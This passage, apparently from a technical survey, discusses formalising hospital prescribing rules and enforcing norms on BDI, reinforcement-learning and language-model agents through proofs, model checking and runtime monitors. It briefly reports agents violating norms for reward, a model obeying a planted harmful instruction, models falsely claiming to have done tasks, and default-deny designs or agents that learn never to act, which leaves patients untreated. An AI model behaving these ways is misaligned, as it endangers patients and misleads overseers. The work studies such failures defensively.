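The translator also has to decide whom the rule binds, because "Do not give" doesn't specify who must comply. If the rule binds only the prescribing agent, the agent complies even when another ward gives the patient a penicillin. If it binds the whole hospital, somebody has to decide which program or person monitors the other wards.

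Finally, each formal rule needs a link to its source, so that a reviewer can compare the two and a developer can find the affected rules when the guideline changes. An entry might look like this, with an invented page number:

```
rule        PEN-1
source      antibiotic guideline, page 12, sentence 3
text        "Do not give penicillin to allergic patients."
binds       prescribing agent
forbids     releasing any drug on the list "penicillins"
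condition   the record shows a penicillin allergy
exception   a later allergy test was negative
```

Formal rules are easier to compare with the source text if each rule corresponds to one passage. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a study of European data protection law, favors rules that each follow a single article over rules assembled from several, and puts related material from other articles into separate sub-rules.

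### When the allergy record is missing

PEN-1 is about patients who are allergic, but the program has only the record, so translating the condition involves a choice that is easy to overlook. Here are three translations in defeasible deontic logic, where `⇒O` creates a duty and `~>O` blocks one. They ignore allergy tests, and `cleared` means that the record explicitly states that the patient has no penicillin allergy.

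```
ban on record     allergy_entry   ⇒O   ¬penicillin

ban by default    patient         ⇒O   ¬penicillin
                  cleared         ~>O  penicillin

ban and ask       patient         ⇒O   ¬penicillin
                  cleared         ~>O  penicillin
                  entry_missing   ⇒O   ask_about_allergy
```

| Allergy record | Ban on record | Ban by default | Ban and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
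| Shows an allergy | Withhold penicillin | Withhold penicillin | Withhold penicillin |
| States that there is none | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Missing | No ban | Withhold penicillin | Withhold penicillin and ask |

All three give the same result when the record is complete, so tests on complete records can't distinguish them. With no record, "ban on record" lets an allergic patient receive amoxicillin. "Ban by default" prevents this but can leave the patient with no drug, because the agent's argument for doxycycline depends on a recorded allergy. "Ban and ask" is the best choice for the prescribing agent, since it has four hours and somebody can usually ask the patient. The hospital would still need a rule for unconscious patients, who can't answer.

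Some rule languages make this choice by convention. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which a fact missing from the list counts as not established, much as with Jason's `not`. A translator who doesn't know the convention may write "ban on record" without deciding to.

### PROforma and a guideline on high blood pressure

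For their 2006 evaluation, Sutton and colleagues translated a real guideline into a system that let patients with high blood pressure have it measured at their local pharmacy instead of visiting a doctor. The pharmacist entered the readings on a web page, and a PROforma program advised whether the patient should return in two, four or eight weeks, needed a change of medication, or needed an urgent referral. If the medication needed changing, the system sent its advice to a doctor, who made the decision and phoned the patient. Six pharmacies took part in the trial, and the researchers planned to identify 250 suitable patients at first.

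The lead clinician adapted a guideline from the British Hypertension Society on paper. When the rest of the team discussed it, they found several ambiguities that they needed further clinical advice to resolve. A translator working alone would have had to guess what those passages meant.

Sutton and colleagues judged PROforma by four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Logical adequacy | Can the language express every distinction that matters? | Mostly |
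| Heuristic power | Can the program draw the conclusions it needs? | Yes |
| Notational convenience | Can people read and write it easily? | The main weakness |
| Explanatory support | Can the program easily explain its advice? | Broadly yes |

The clinical logic broke down into simple comparisons that PROforma handled well, and its arguments for and against each candidate gave users natural explanations. However, PROforma had no way to state or check that the program should recommend only one action at a time, which is a serious safety gap because other software relied on this restriction. It also required a separate copy of an argument for each candidate it affected, which made it easy to update one copy of the allergy condition and forget the other.

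The team drew its models in UML, a general-purpose notation for software diagrams, because it needed printed diagrams to discuss with clinicians. A PROforma diagram shows the tasks and their order but not the conditions that lead to them. A clinician reading one could see that the program sometimes tells patients to return in two weeks, but not under what conditions. A UML activity diagram shows each condition on the arrow it controls.

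The UML diagrams then had to be translated into PROforma, and this second translation wasn't always straightforward. A condition on a UML arrow applies only when a task is reached by that arrow, whereas a PROforma precondition applies however the task is reached. Explanations also got worse because the decisions in the program no longer matched the choice points in the diagrams. Sutton and colleagues conclude that a project should ideally use one notation from the first interview to the finished program.

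They also kept the calculation of each patient's risk of heart disease out of PROforma and put it in a separate component, because checking that formula takes a statistician or an epidemiologist. It is sensible to divide a rule set so that each part contains only what its reviewers are competent to check.

The evaluation consists mainly of the developer's own comments, which the team discussed until they agreed, and it did not measure the effect on patients. Sutton was also one of the main designers of Tallis, the version of PROforma that the project used, so his criticisms are more convincing than his praise.

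### Translation by language models

Language models could speed up the slowest part of the work. Horner and colleagues tested several on 22 passages about complaints from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. The prompt described the steps (define the terms, find the if-then structure, identify the duties, write the rules) and included three worked examples. They compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written for the same passages.

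| Model and method | Rules produced | Rules that fully matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 |
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, after training on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 |

Even the trained model missed 16 of the experts' 52 rules, or 31 per cent. It also produced nine rules that matched none of the experts', but these were not necessarily wrong. In one passage, the code requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment. Some models included this duty and lost points for it, because the experts had left it out. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But the test left out rankings between rules, which hospital rules often need.

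The kinds of error are more useful to a reviewer than the totals:

| Error | In the telecommunications code | A hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ban | Rules permit closing a complaint in certain cases, but none forbids it otherwise | A confirmed dose may go out, but nothing forbids releasing an unconfirmed one |
| "And" instead of "or" | A rule requires several conditions where any one should be enough | The agent withholds penicillin only if both the record and the family report an allergy |
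| Several names for one thing | `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days` | `confirmed` and `dose_confirmed` |
| Broken cross-reference | A rule depends on compliance with another clause, which no rule can establish | Release depends on `section_3_followed`, which nothing ever sets |

The models were better at telling duties, permissions and bans apart, and they made no such mistakes after the early versions of the prompt. The naming problem remained even when the models were shown a list of terms they had already used, because they reused more of the terms but often in the wrong places.

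Nguyen and colleagues used four language models to check the work of a fifth. The fifth model wrote a scenario, a set of rules and the relevant facts for an article of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The other four scored the result for realism, form, logic and law, and returned their criticisms until the average score passed 70 out of 100. Six people then reviewed the 120 samples that seemed clearest among the 400 that passed, and a legal expert reviewed their verdicts. Because the review covered only those 120, it shows what kinds of error get past such checks but not how common those errors are.

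One of the errors was about whom a rule applies to. In the scenario, the manufacturer SteelForm hires a health provider to examine its machine operators, and the law lets the provider process their medical data. The generated rules assessed the whole programme at once, so they also allowed SteelForm's personnel department to use the workers' anxiety scores, which is illegal. The code ran and its logic was consistent despite this error. Nguyen and colleagues found that models did well on rights with a short list of conditions, and badly on absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to act, such as missing a treatment deadline.

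Models also tend to make vague terms precise. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, a customised ChatGPT-5 translated the GDPR's article on lawful processing, and legal experts reviewed the result without counting the errors. Under the regulation, tying a service to unnecessary consent is one of several signs that the consent was not freely given, but the model turned this into a rule that such consent is never freely given. A clinical guideline that says "consider an alternative if kidney function is poor" could easily become a ban in the same way.

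Language models are therefore useful for first drafts, provided that someone with the right expertise compares every rule with its source. That comparison is easier for hospital guidelines than for laws. As Horner and colleagues point out, only judges can settle what a law means, and only for provisions that reach them in a dispute. The committee that wrote a hospital guideline is usually still available to answer questions.

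### Contradictions and rules that never apply

A program can find some errors from the rules alone. To find unreachable rules, it follows a short procedure:

1. List every fact that people, records and other programs can supply.
2. Find the rules whose conditions are all on the list, and add their conclusions to it.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing.
4. Report every rule that never qualified.

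This would catch the broken cross-reference in the telecommunications code. It misses rules that can apply but always lose to a stronger one, and it can miss errors in negative conditions. If the pharmacy's message sets `confirmed` but the ban tests for `not dose_confirmed`, the ban always applies and no patient gets a drug. The program should therefore also report every term that a condition uses but nothing can supply.

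To find contradictions, the program looks for pairs of rules with opposite conclusions, checks whether some combination of facts triggers both, and reports the pair if neither rule is ranked above the other. The search depends on consistent vocabulary. One model in the telecommunications test used the term `cannotResolveIn15Days`, which a search would treat as unrelated to `resolveIn15Days`, although the two conflict.

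The search also requires information about how actions are connected. The 14:00 deadline applies to starting treatment and the ban on unconfirmed doses applies to releasing a dose, so the two rules don't directly contradict each other. If the developer adds that treatment can't start without a release, the search finds the conflict, and the committee can rank the two rules before the agent goes into service.

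### Replaying test cases

A rule set can be consistent and still be wrong, so the hospital also needs to test it on cases with known answers. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, one test concerns a bank that keeps using a customer's data after he withdraws his consent. The program concludes that this is unlawful and draws a diagram that marks each condition as met or failed. If the answer had been wrong, a lawyer could have used the marks to find the faulty rule.

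Test cases need to include missing information. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations, but 81 if each fact can also be missing. Many of the additional 65 are unlikely, but they include the case that distinguishes the three penicillin rules. A developer can also run all the combinations without specifying expected answers and look for results that should never occur, such as two PROforma actions becoming active at once.

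The person who translated a rule shouldn't also write its test cases, because a misreading would appear in both. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one model wrote the scenario, the rules and the facts. In one scenario, Anna orders an asthma inhaler from an online pharmacy and leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. The model nevertheless recorded as a fact that her rights did not outweigh the pharmacy's interest in sending them, and the four checking models accepted this. For the hospital, pharmacists could write cases from past incidents without seeing the formal rules. The developer should rerun all the cases after every change.

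### Proving properties of a GOAL program

Unlike testing, a proof can cover every run of a program, including orders of events that nobody thought to test. This is particularly useful for GOAL, where the order of actions can vary between runs.

The method that de Boer and colleagues supply uses Hoare triples, a standard tool for reasoning about programs. The triple `{φ} b {ψ}` means that if φ holds when the agent attempts action b, then ψ holds afterwards. If the conditions for b are false, the attempt changes nothing. Suppose the developer wants to prove that the agent never believes it has released the dose before it believes the dose is confirmed:

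```
property    ¬B(released)  unless  B(confirmed)
```

"Unless" means that if the left side is true, it stays true until the right side becomes true, which may never happen. De Boer and colleagues prove that such a property holds in every run exactly when one triple holds for each action b in the program:

```
{ ¬B(released) ∧ ¬B(confirmed) }   b   { ¬B(released) ∨ B(confirmed) }
```

If the prescribing agent has three actions, the proof has three steps:

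| Action | Why the triple holds |
|---|---|
| `ask_pharmacy` | It changes neither belief |
| `record_reply` | It may add `confirmed` but never adds `released` |
| `release` | The program allows it only if `B(confirmed)` holds, so here the attempt changes nothing |

If the developer had left `B(confirmed)` out of the condition for `release`, the last step would fail and expose the mistake. The developer never has to examine whole runs, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the program.

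The proof relies on the developer's descriptions of what each action changes and leaves unchanged. If a fault in `record_reply` sometimes adds `released`, the proof doesn't apply to the actual program. De Boer and colleagues also prove that their book-buying agent eventually succeeds, but such proofs set no limit on how long this takes. Strictly, this proof shows only that the agent eventually believes it has bought the books.

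### Model checking

Model checking automates the search through possible runs, usually by examining every run of a simplified model of the system. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a variant that examines the runs of the actual program. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed this approach for BDI agents. Their tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works with languages whose interpreters use AJPF's software toolkit, notably Gwendolen. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) also mentions a model checker built specifically for GOAL.

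The developer writes the property in temporal logic, with additional terms for what an agent believes and does. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) uses this notation for a program that drives a car. In a simplified form, a property for the hospital would be:

```
□ ( does(prescriber, release_dose)  →  B(prescriber, dose_confirmed) )
```

The box means "always", so the property requires the prescribing agent to believe that the dose is confirmed whenever it releases the dose. AJPF checks this by trying the different sequences of events that the agent can face. The confirmation may arrive early, late or never, and the allergy test may come back before or after it. If some sequence leads to a release without the belief, the developer can study it and correct the program.

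If the check succeeds, no sequence the checker can generate makes this program release the dose without that belief. This is a much stronger result than passing a few hundred tests, and it applies to the code that will run in the hospital. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that the check happens before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

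An agent that never releases anything also satisfies the property. The developer therefore needs a second property, such as "if the agent believes the dose is confirmed and the patient is untreated, it eventually releases the dose." "Eventually" again sets no time limit. There may also be too many sequences to check. If ten yes-or-no facts can change at every step, each step has 1,024 possible inputs, and developers may have to simplify their model of the agent's surroundings before the check can finish.

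### Beliefs and rules that a proof takes for granted

Both methods check the agent's choices given its beliefs. If the pharmacy confirms a dose meant for another patient, the agent believes that this dose is confirmed and releases it. The patient then gets the wrong dose even though the property holds.

Nor can a proof show that a rule is right. The developer might check either of these properties for amoxicillin:

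```
□ ( does(prescriber, release_amoxicillin)  →  ¬B(prescriber, allergic) )

□ ( does(prescriber, release_amoxicillin)  →  B(prescriber, ¬allergic) )
```

The formulas differ in the same way as Jason's two negations. An agent with the "ban on record" rule satisfies the upper formula but not the lower one, so a proof of the upper formula succeeds even though an allergic patient with no record can still receive amoxicillin.

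Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, accepts the same limit for agents built on language models. His agents can only propose changes, and a central program accepts a change only if it preserves a list of stated conditions. He proves that the conditions hold even if a language model invents its proposals or an attacker manipulates the model. But he explicitly excludes from this guarantee the case where the conditions don't express the real policy, and the system would still enforce them.

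One way researchers have responded to the problem of false beliefs is to include more of the agent's environment in the check. If the environment is also a Java program, AJPF can check it together with the agent, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* explains. The developer could then write an environment in which confirmations sometimes go to the wrong patient, and see whether the agent detects this. The check covers only the failures that the developer thinks to include.

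Another response is to divide the responsibility. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each module of a robot a contract that states what the module guarantees, and uses AJPF to check the decision-making agent against its own contract. In the hospital, the module that reads patient records could guarantee that it reports "no allergy" only if somebody asked the patient and entered the answer. The proof about the agent could then rely on that guarantee, and an audit of the ward would need to check whether staff do ask.

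Probabilities can describe errors that nobody can rule out. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates a BDI agent into a form that PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can analyse. If one confirmation in 1,000 belonged to a different dose and the agent released 200 doses a day, it would release a wrongly confirmed dose about once every five days without ever violating the property. If the hospital has a reliable estimate of the error rate, it can compare the resulting rate of wrongly confirmed doses with what it is willing to accept. It can also add runtime checks and use an assurance case to connect each proof to evidence for its assumptions.

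The main response to wrong rules is to consult the experts again. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language, so people without formal training can compare them with what they wanted. The wording needs care, because a pharmacist who reads "the agent never releases amoxicillin if it believes that the patient is allergic" may well approve it without thinking of patients who have no allergy record. The developer should show the pharmacist that sentence next to the row for the missing record and ask whether the result is acceptable.

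## Enforcing obligations on learning agents and language-model agents

Proofs and model checking work on agents with written rules. If the prescribing agent were a neural network or a language model, it would have no such rules to examine. The ban on unconfirmed doses would exist only as a tendency in the agent's behaviour, and the hospital would need a separate component to enforce it.

### What training and instructions cannot guarantee

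A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, using rewards and penalties to form a policy that selects an action for each situation. A developer could penalise the agent in a simulator each time it released an unconfirmed dose. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues objected in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) that such penalties don't guarantee the desired behaviour, and that a trained policy can't show why an action complies with a norm. Even a small change to a norm also requires retraining the agent.

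With a language model, the developer can write the ban into the model's instructions, but the model still has to interpret them. The designers of A2AS, an industry security framework that relies mainly on such instructions, acknowledge that variations in a model's reasoning can lead it to misread a policy or comply only in part (cited in Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*).

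Both groups therefore move the decision into an ordinary program outside the agent, which gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts.

### Checking an action before it takes effect

Most systems of this kind follow roughly the same procedure. In the hospital it would be:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as releasing a dose of doxycycline.
2. A program outside the agent intercepts the proposal before anything happens.
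3. The program converts the proposal and its circumstances into facts: who wants to act, what the action is, which drug and patient it concerns, and whether the pharmacy has confirmed the dose.
4. It queries the norms with these facts.
5. It permits the action, blocks it, or permits it and adds a duty.
6. It returns the result to the agent, with a reason if it blocked the action, so that the agent can try something else.

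The facts in step 3 should come from the hospital's records wherever possible. If the program asks the agent whether the pharmacy has confirmed the dose, the ban is only as reliable as the agent's answer.

The procedure starts only when the agent proposes something. It can enforce the ban on unconfirmed doses, but if the agent proposes nothing, 14:00 can pass without a check.

### The normative supervisor

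The supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues built in 2021 filters the actions available to a trained agent. It uses a prover for defeasible deontic logic to identify the actions that violate a norm, removes them, and leaves the policy to choose the best of the rest.

They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", the player can also eat the ghosts, for 200 extra points each. The norm in the test forbids eating ghosts.

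The agent can only move in four directions or stop, so the norm base needs further rules to define which moves count as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if the ghost is edible and at most one cell away from the square to the north. The agent can't predict where the ghost will go, so the rule forbids any move that might lead to eating it. A hospital would need similar rules to connect "release dose 17" with "give penicillin".

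When every possible action violates a norm, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and picks the action with the highest score. This does not resolve the conflict at 13:50. Releasing the dose complies with the deadline but violates the ban, and holding it does the reverse, so both actions score 0.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also used the supervisor during training. Whenever the prover found that an action violated a norm, the agent received a penalty. The agent kept separate estimates of the points and the penalties that each action would lead to. One version combined the two with weights, and another minimised penalties first and then maximised points. Both learned the same behaviour. The game was a small one, with a 5 × 3 grid, one ghost and 11 food pellets. After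 9,000 training games, Neufeld tested each agent on 1,000 more:

| Training | Supervisor filters actions | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone prevented about five-sixths of the violations, leaving 142 in 1,000 games. Filtering alone prevented all of them, but the agent played much worse because it had never learned to win within the rules. Neufeld compares this agent to a self-driving car that finds out that a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back, instead of planning another route from the start. A prescribing agent that first encountered the ban when it tried to release a dose would have the same problem, because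 it would have had no reason to follow up with the pharmacy earlier.

Combining penalties with filtering worked best, with one violation in 1,000 games. In that game, Pac-Man ate the power pellet and collided with the ghost at the same moment, so the ghost became edible during a move the supervisor had already allowed. Facts can also change between the check and the action in a hospital, for instance if a pharmacist withdraws a confirmation. That interval should be as short as possible, and the release itself should fail if the confirmation is no longer there.

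The training method handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly. Suppose the agent must start treatment, and must call a doctor if it doesn't. Its only other option is to do nothing. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the duty to start treatment forbids the other two. It therefore receives the same penalty for calling a doctor as for doing nothing, so the penalty gives it no incentive to call a doctor instead.

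### Later work on learning norms

Researchers have since tried to teach agents more complicated norms. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) added violation counting to widen the range of norms from which an agent can learn. Earlier methods typically store a value for every combination of situation and action, which is impossible in a complex environment, so Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) train neural networks instead in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. Their agents learn norms with deadlines and norms that conflict. The developer specifies what violates each norm and sets a penalty for violating it. Rewarding compliance had worked less well in earlier research, because an agent could collect more reward by making a task last longer.

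In the 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues also warn against ranking norms too strictly. If every action carries some risk of violating the most important norm, an agent that always puts that norm first may ignore the other norms and its own task. A prescribing agent could learn never to release a drug, because any dose might be wrong. The researchers instead let a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight deterioration on a higher-ranked one. In a hospital, a clinician would have to decide what counts as slight.

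The pipeline in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* combines penalties with arguments and judges actions after the agent has taken them. For each norm, models of several stakeholders supply arguments for exceptions, and a program computes the grounded extension. If the norm survives and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a violation signal. The agent then learns to minimise violations first and maximise its reward second.

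The thesis tests this on a simulated taxi in a 10 × 10 grid. The taxi must keep off the pavement, obey the speed limit and not stop on the road. Being a taxi is an argument for an exception to the stopping rule, but a nearby parking space defeats that argument. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points while avoiding violations. It also learned to obey the speed limit when an operator reimposed it in a situation that would normally have been an exception. In another test, a taxi allowed one violation cut across the pavement to earn more points.

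The thesis makes two fair criticisms of the 2021 supervisor. The first is that a filter that checks only the next action can permit an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. In the hospital case, for example, waiting quietly at 11:00 violates nothing but makes the conflict at 13:50 more likely. The second is that if no action is legal, an agent that has learned nothing about violations may choose badly.

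However, the pipeline lacks the guarantee that a filter provides. After training, the developer can remove the stakeholder models to protect their owners' private information, and then nothing checks the agent's actions while it runs. The agent also learns by violating norms, so it has to be trained in a simulator. For a hospital, the 2022 results suggest both training the agent with the norms and keeping the filter once the agent is in service.

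### AgenticRei

A language-model agent usually acts through tools, which are programs that it calls to send a message, change a record or release a dose. AgenticRei, the system that Joshi and colleagues propose, intercepts these calls as well as messages to other agents. It uses Rei, an existing policy framework in which each rule is an object with a name:

| Object | Example from Joshi and colleagues | Hospital equivalent |
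|---|---|---|
| Permission | An agent may install software on a managed computer | The agent may release a confirmed dose |
| Prohibition | No agent may export regulated data | The agent may not release an unconfirmed dose |
| Obligation | After installing software, notify the head of security | After releasing a dose, notify the ward |
| Dispensation | No report to the authorities if the customer is exempt | No notification if a ward nurse collects the dose in person |

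A fifth kind of object, a rule priority, specifies which of two rules prevails. In one example, a company forbids exporting regulated data, but an agent with a credential from the compliance office may export it because the permission outranks the ban. The policy specifies which office's credentials count.

In Rei, the term "dispensation" applies only to waiving an agent's duty to act. To let a doctor authorise the release of an unconfirmed dose, the hospital would instead write a permission that requires the doctor's credential and rank it above the ban.

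The system reduces each call to an agent, an action and a resource, looks for rules that apply, and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". It returns "default-deny" if no rule permits the action, or if the engine fails or takes too long. The hospital should write the ban on unconfirmed doses as an explicit prohibition, even though default denial would block them. Otherwise a nurse who sees "default-deny" can't tell whether the dose is unconfirmed or the engine has crashed.

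Rules can refer to classes of things. For example, a ban on penicillins covers amoxicillin and every other drug that the hospital's drug list classes as a penicillin, including any added to the class later. If somebody adds a new penicillin to the list but forgets to class it as one, the ban doesn't apply to it, and a general permission to release confirmed doses may allow its release.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The query took less than one millisecond, and the rest was communication between programs. Joshi and colleagues offer worked examples, but no trials, as evidence that the rules are adequate.

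AgenticRei is a prototype that can load policies, intercept an action, and return a decision with any duties attached. It only simulates credential checks, by comparing the issuer's name with a list of trusted issuers. It doesn't verify cryptographic signatures, so it couldn't tell a real confirmation from a message that merely carried the pharmacy's name. Integration with production agent software is still under way, and Rei can't check a set of policies for conflicts in advance.

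### The duty to notify the ward

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the agent must notify the ward within five minutes of releasing a dose. In the style of Rei, with the definitions of the terms left out, a developer could write:

```
hosp:Ob_NotifyWard  a  deontic:Obligation ;
    deontic:actor       hosp:PrescribingAgent ;
    deontic:action      hosp:NotifyWard ;
    deontic:obligedTo   hosp:Ward .

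hosp:Perm_ReleaseDose  a  deontic:Permission ;
    deontic:actor       hosp:PrescribingAgent ;
    deontic:action      hosp:ReleaseDose ;
    deontic:constraint  hosp:IsConfirmedDose ;
    deontic:provision   hosp:Ob_NotifyWard .

hosp:ReleasePolicy  a  policy:Policy ;
    policy:grants           hosp:Perm_ReleaseDose ;
    policy:defaultBehavior  metapolicy:ExplicitPermImplicitProh .
```

The word `a` means "is a". The `provision` line attaches the duty to the permission, so permitting a release creates the duty. The last line makes denial the default.

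Suppose the pharmacy has confirmed the doxycycline, and at 11:06 the agent asks to release it. The engine finds that the permission applies and returns "permit" together with the duty. A separate component, the obligation manager, registers the duty with its deadline. The release goes ahead, and the result sent to the agent includes a reminder to notify the ward. If the duty is still open at 11:11, the manager raises an alarm.

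The five-minute limit doesn't appear in the policy. The paper's example of a duty with a time limit, a report due within 15 days, gives the limit in a comment for human readers. A reviewer who approves the policy text should therefore also check which deadline the obligation manager uses.

### Can other policy engines express obligations?

Joshi and colleagues claim that common policy engines, such as XACML, Cedar and Rego (the language of the Open Policy Agent), address only permission and prohibition. This claim is too strong, because they acknowledge later in the same paper that XACML has obligations, which are instructions to the component that enforces a decision. In their account, XACML lacks a way to track an obligation from its creation to its fulfilment.

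According to the AgenticRei paper, neither Rego nor Cedar has a built-in construct for obligations. The paper describes a workaround in which the developer writes a separate rule to check whether the required event has happened, and links it to the first rule by hand. These engines can therefore support a duty to notify the ward, but each project must build and test part of the mechanism. AgenticRei differs from them less than the claim suggests, since it also leaves deadline tracking to a program outside the policy language.

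The paper gives code only for Rei, so it doesn't show how much longer or more fragile the same policy would be in the other engines. A hospital that already uses one of those engines should check its current documentation and then test the ward rule in that engine. The test should include a release after which the agent never notifies the ward, because a missing mechanism would show up in that case.

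### Rules about several steps

Checking actions one at a time misses some violations. Suppose the pharmacy confirms a dose at 11:05, somebody changes the tablet strength at 11:20, and the agent releases the tablets at 11:30. Each step may be allowed on its own, but the patient gets a dose that nobody has confirmed.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for rules of this kind. Its main example is an agent that organises the evacuation of casualties. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may cross the front line, and an aircraft without one may carry ammunition, but doing both on one flight is a violation. To detect it, the system has to record that the aircraft received the marking, track its location, and identify ammunition in the free text of the cargo list.

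Three monitors cover these aspects. The first checks places, including where data may go, the second checks order and timing, and the third checks what texts contain. Each returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. A "presumably" verdict rests on a rule of thumb, such as checking a text for suspicious words. The overall verdict is the worst of the three. The operator decides whether the system blocks presumed violations or refers them to a person.

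Before the agent's action takes effect, the system simulates it on a copy of its world model and runs the monitors on the result. It allows the real action only if the verdict is acceptable. Checking takes a few microseconds per event.

In a first test on nine sequences of actions that led to a violation, each monitor alone missed seven and the best pair missed three. All three together missed none, provided the system also blocked presumed violations. The three blocked none of nine lawful sequences.

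The largest test of the whole loop was a simulation of 400 evacuations. The planner tried to get an urgent casualty and the medical record to a facility as fast as possible, without knowing the rules on who may receive such records. It was a fixed program, not a language model, so that enforcement was the only difference between the runs:

| | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
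| Evacuations with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Evacuations in which the record arrived | 100% | 85.0% |

The system blocked at least one action in 308 evacuations. In 248 of these (80.5 per cent), the planner found a lawful alternative, typically with two extra tool calls. It could do this because each refusal included the reason. If the place was wrong, the planner tried the next facility, and if an authorisation was missing, it requested one. The planner abandoned the other 60 evacuations, in which no permitted facility was within reach.

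The fall from 77 per cent to zero is good evidence that the mechanism works on the rules and situations its designers built it for. It is much weaker evidence that the mechanism works on unfamiliar ones, because Kekatos and colleagues wrote both the rules and the scenarios. They also ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 12 episodes in each of four conditions. With enforcement, there were no violations. Without it, the model committed violations in one of the 12 ordinary episodes and in six of the 12 with a planted harmful instruction. Enforcement also blocked an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary episode, so much of the work it stopped was probably harmless. The monitor for texts used a fixed list of words, so a differently worded note would get past it.

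### Wrong facts

An enforcement program, like a proof about the agent's beliefs, can't correct errors in the facts it receives. For instance, it might treat a dose as confirmed because the pharmacy confirmed a different dose for the same patient.

Errors of this kind can also block lawful actions. In an early version of the system by Kekatos and colleagues, one function looked up an authorisation under the partner organisation's name and another under the partner's security domain, so the system refused all 33 lawful requests of one type. The hand-written tests did not reveal the error because none of them contained an authorisation for that step, but randomly generated variants did reveal it.

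Missing facts need the same care as when translating guidelines, because this system treats a condition about something with no recorded location as false. Before its own system goes live, the hospital should compare the extracted facts with the source records for a sample of real cases, including some with incomplete records.

### Actions that nobody checks

A rule holds only if every route to the forbidden result passes through the check. The ban on unconfirmed doses may cover the agent's `release` tool, but a drug can also reach a patient through a transfer between wards, a repeat order or a change to an existing prescription. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools in their own system that could put a record somewhere without passing through the monitor for places. They conclude that completeness depends on the set of tools, and that improving the rules cannot establish it.

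Their remedy was a test that uses each tool that can place a record to try to place one where the rules forbid it. The test fails unless the system refuses every attempt. The hospital could run a similar test by trying an unconfirmed dose with every tool that can get a drug to a patient, and repeat it whenever a supplier adds or changes a tool.

The check must also establish who supplied each piece of evidence. A confirmation should count only if it came from the pharmacy, and an authorisation only if it came from someone other than the agent that needs it.

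### Duties that the agent reports but does not perform

AgenticRei guarantees that the duty to notify the ward is created, but not that the agent performs it. The duty falls due after the dose has left the pharmacy, when there is no longer an action to block. Joshi and colleagues therefore rely on deadlines, alarms and later audits, and they are still working out what should count as evidence that an agent has performed a duty.

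The agent's own statement is poor evidence, since language models sometimes claim to have done things they have not. The obligation manager should close the duty only when the ward's system acknowledges the message. Joshi and colleagues similarly propose, for their own example, a signed receipt from the system that received the notification.

For a duty this simple, the hospital can avoid the problem by having ordinary code send the notification after every release. If a patient could be harmed because the ward doesn't know about a dose, the notification should come before the release. The hospital would then make the ward's acknowledgement a condition of the permission, and the check can enforce that condition.

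### When blocking causes harm

Default denial is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Not installing software or not exporting data is usually safe, but if the prescribing agent abandons its task, a patient with pneumonia goes without an antibiotic. In the simulation, the 60 abandoned evacuations resulted from obeying the rules on medical records.

A time limit can make this worse. The evacuation agent has a rule that urgent casualties must leave within an hour. When the agent requests a launch, the monitor checks the rule and flags a violation if the casualty's report is more than an hour old. Applied literally, the rule would then make the system refuse to launch, and the casualty would wait even longer. The PROforma plan that abandons treatment at 14:01 has the same fault. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet express a duty such as "the casualty must reach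 a surgical facility".

Duties to act therefore need a separate mechanism that runs on a clock and doesn't wait for the agent. In the hospital, it would check at fixed times whether treatment had started and call a doctor early enough to be useful (13:10 in the earlier calculation). Every refusal should also trigger a next step. "Dose not confirmed" should prompt another request to the pharmacy, and a second refusal should alert a person.

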